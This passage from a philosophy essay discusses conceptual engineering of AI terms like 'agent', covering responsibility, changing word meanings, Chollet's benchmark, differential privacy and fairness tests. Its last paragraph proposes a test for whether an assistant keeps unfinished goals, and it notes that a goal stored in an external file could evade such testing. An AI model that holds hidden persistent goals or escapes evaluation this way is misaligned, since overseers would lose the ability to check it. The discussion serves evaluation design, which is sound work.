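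The example of dogs suggests that this conclusion is avoidable, since an owner can be liable for a dog that bites. Similarly, a warning that an AI system may act in ways its developers didn't choose needn't excuse the developers. But a company could tell customers that a ruinous plan was "the agent's decision", so anyone who keeps the word "agent" should say that it doesn't transfer responsibility to the system.

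A new term avoids much of this. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients breathing indefinitely without significant brain activity, and doctors didn't know whether to treat them as alive or dead. Hopster and Löhr recount that the solution was a new concept, brain death, with its own rules for doctors and families.

### Can anyone change what a word means?

Cappelen doubts that people can change meanings deliberately. According to Koch and colleagues, he thinks a word's meaning depends on its history since people introduced it, on how experts use it, and on what the world is like. Nobody fully understands these factors or controls them. One of his examples is the US Supreme Court's decision to count corporations as persons, which did not change what "person" means in English.

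Thomasson replies that if meanings are social norms, people can change them as they change other norms, through public argument, official decisions and the example of people others imitate. The court failed because its new meaning was too far from the ordinary one, though it did create a technical meaning for lawyers. Psychiatrists' official definition of "depression" still competes with the everyday meaning, a problem they did not face with "bipolar disorder", which had no everyday meaning. Building a new word from familiar parts also helps. The psychologist George Weinberg introduced "homophobic" in 1969, and its parts made it easy to understand and suggested that the problem was the aversion, not homosexuality.

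Many projects don't need to change ordinary language. Koch and colleagues report Pinder's example of a football pundit who uses "statistician" for fans who never play but know all the numbers, and then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians do. The new definition succeeds if listeners follow the argument. MacDermott and colleagues need only this kind of understanding for MEG. A regulator also needs official authority. Someone who warns the public about "AI agents" depends on the ordinary meaning, which is the hardest to change.

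*Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that people maintain concepts through constant work, by using them, disputing them and correcting one another. It holds that a philosopher who revises a concept is taking part in that work, and it rejects the picture of a designer who first makes a concept and then persuades others to adopt it. This account describes "agent" well, since companies, regulators and researchers already compete over the word.

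### Making a definition usable

Grote and Huang think a new definition can spread within machine learning through a few influential papers or a change in the textbooks. In their view, it has to stay reasonably close to the old concept, and researchers have to be able to turn it into something they can compute or test. In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and published a benchmark of puzzles to measure it. The benchmark became the basis of a million-dollar competition and helped the definition spread widely.

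Differential privacy spread further, to companies and governments. It limits how much one person's data can affect the results that someone publishes from a dataset. Let M be the method that produces the results, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For every set of possible results S,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, a result with a probability of 0.5 without your data has a probability of at most 0.55 with it. This guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the published results, which makes differential privacy much like one of Wentworth's True Names. Grote and Huang attribute its success partly to ε and δ, which give officials and companies a shared vocabulary for negotiating how much privacy to require.

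The demand for a usable test can also weaken a concept. Many people think a fair algorithm should treat combinations of groups, such as Black Christian women, fairly, and not just each group separately. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and some may contain too few people for a meaningful test. Some methods therefore relax the standard for small groups, which often need protection most.

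A test for lasting goals could also leave out an important case, in which the goal is stored outside the assistant. Developers could give the planning assistant a task, end the conversation halfway through, and then ask it for plans on unrelated subjects. If those plans favoured the unfinished task more than plans from a copy that had never received it, the assistant would have kept the goal. This test is easy to run and repeat, but an assistant that showed no such preference could still be part of a company's arrangement for pursuing a goal stored in a file. To detect that, the developers would have to test the assistant together with the file and whatever carries out the assistant's plans.
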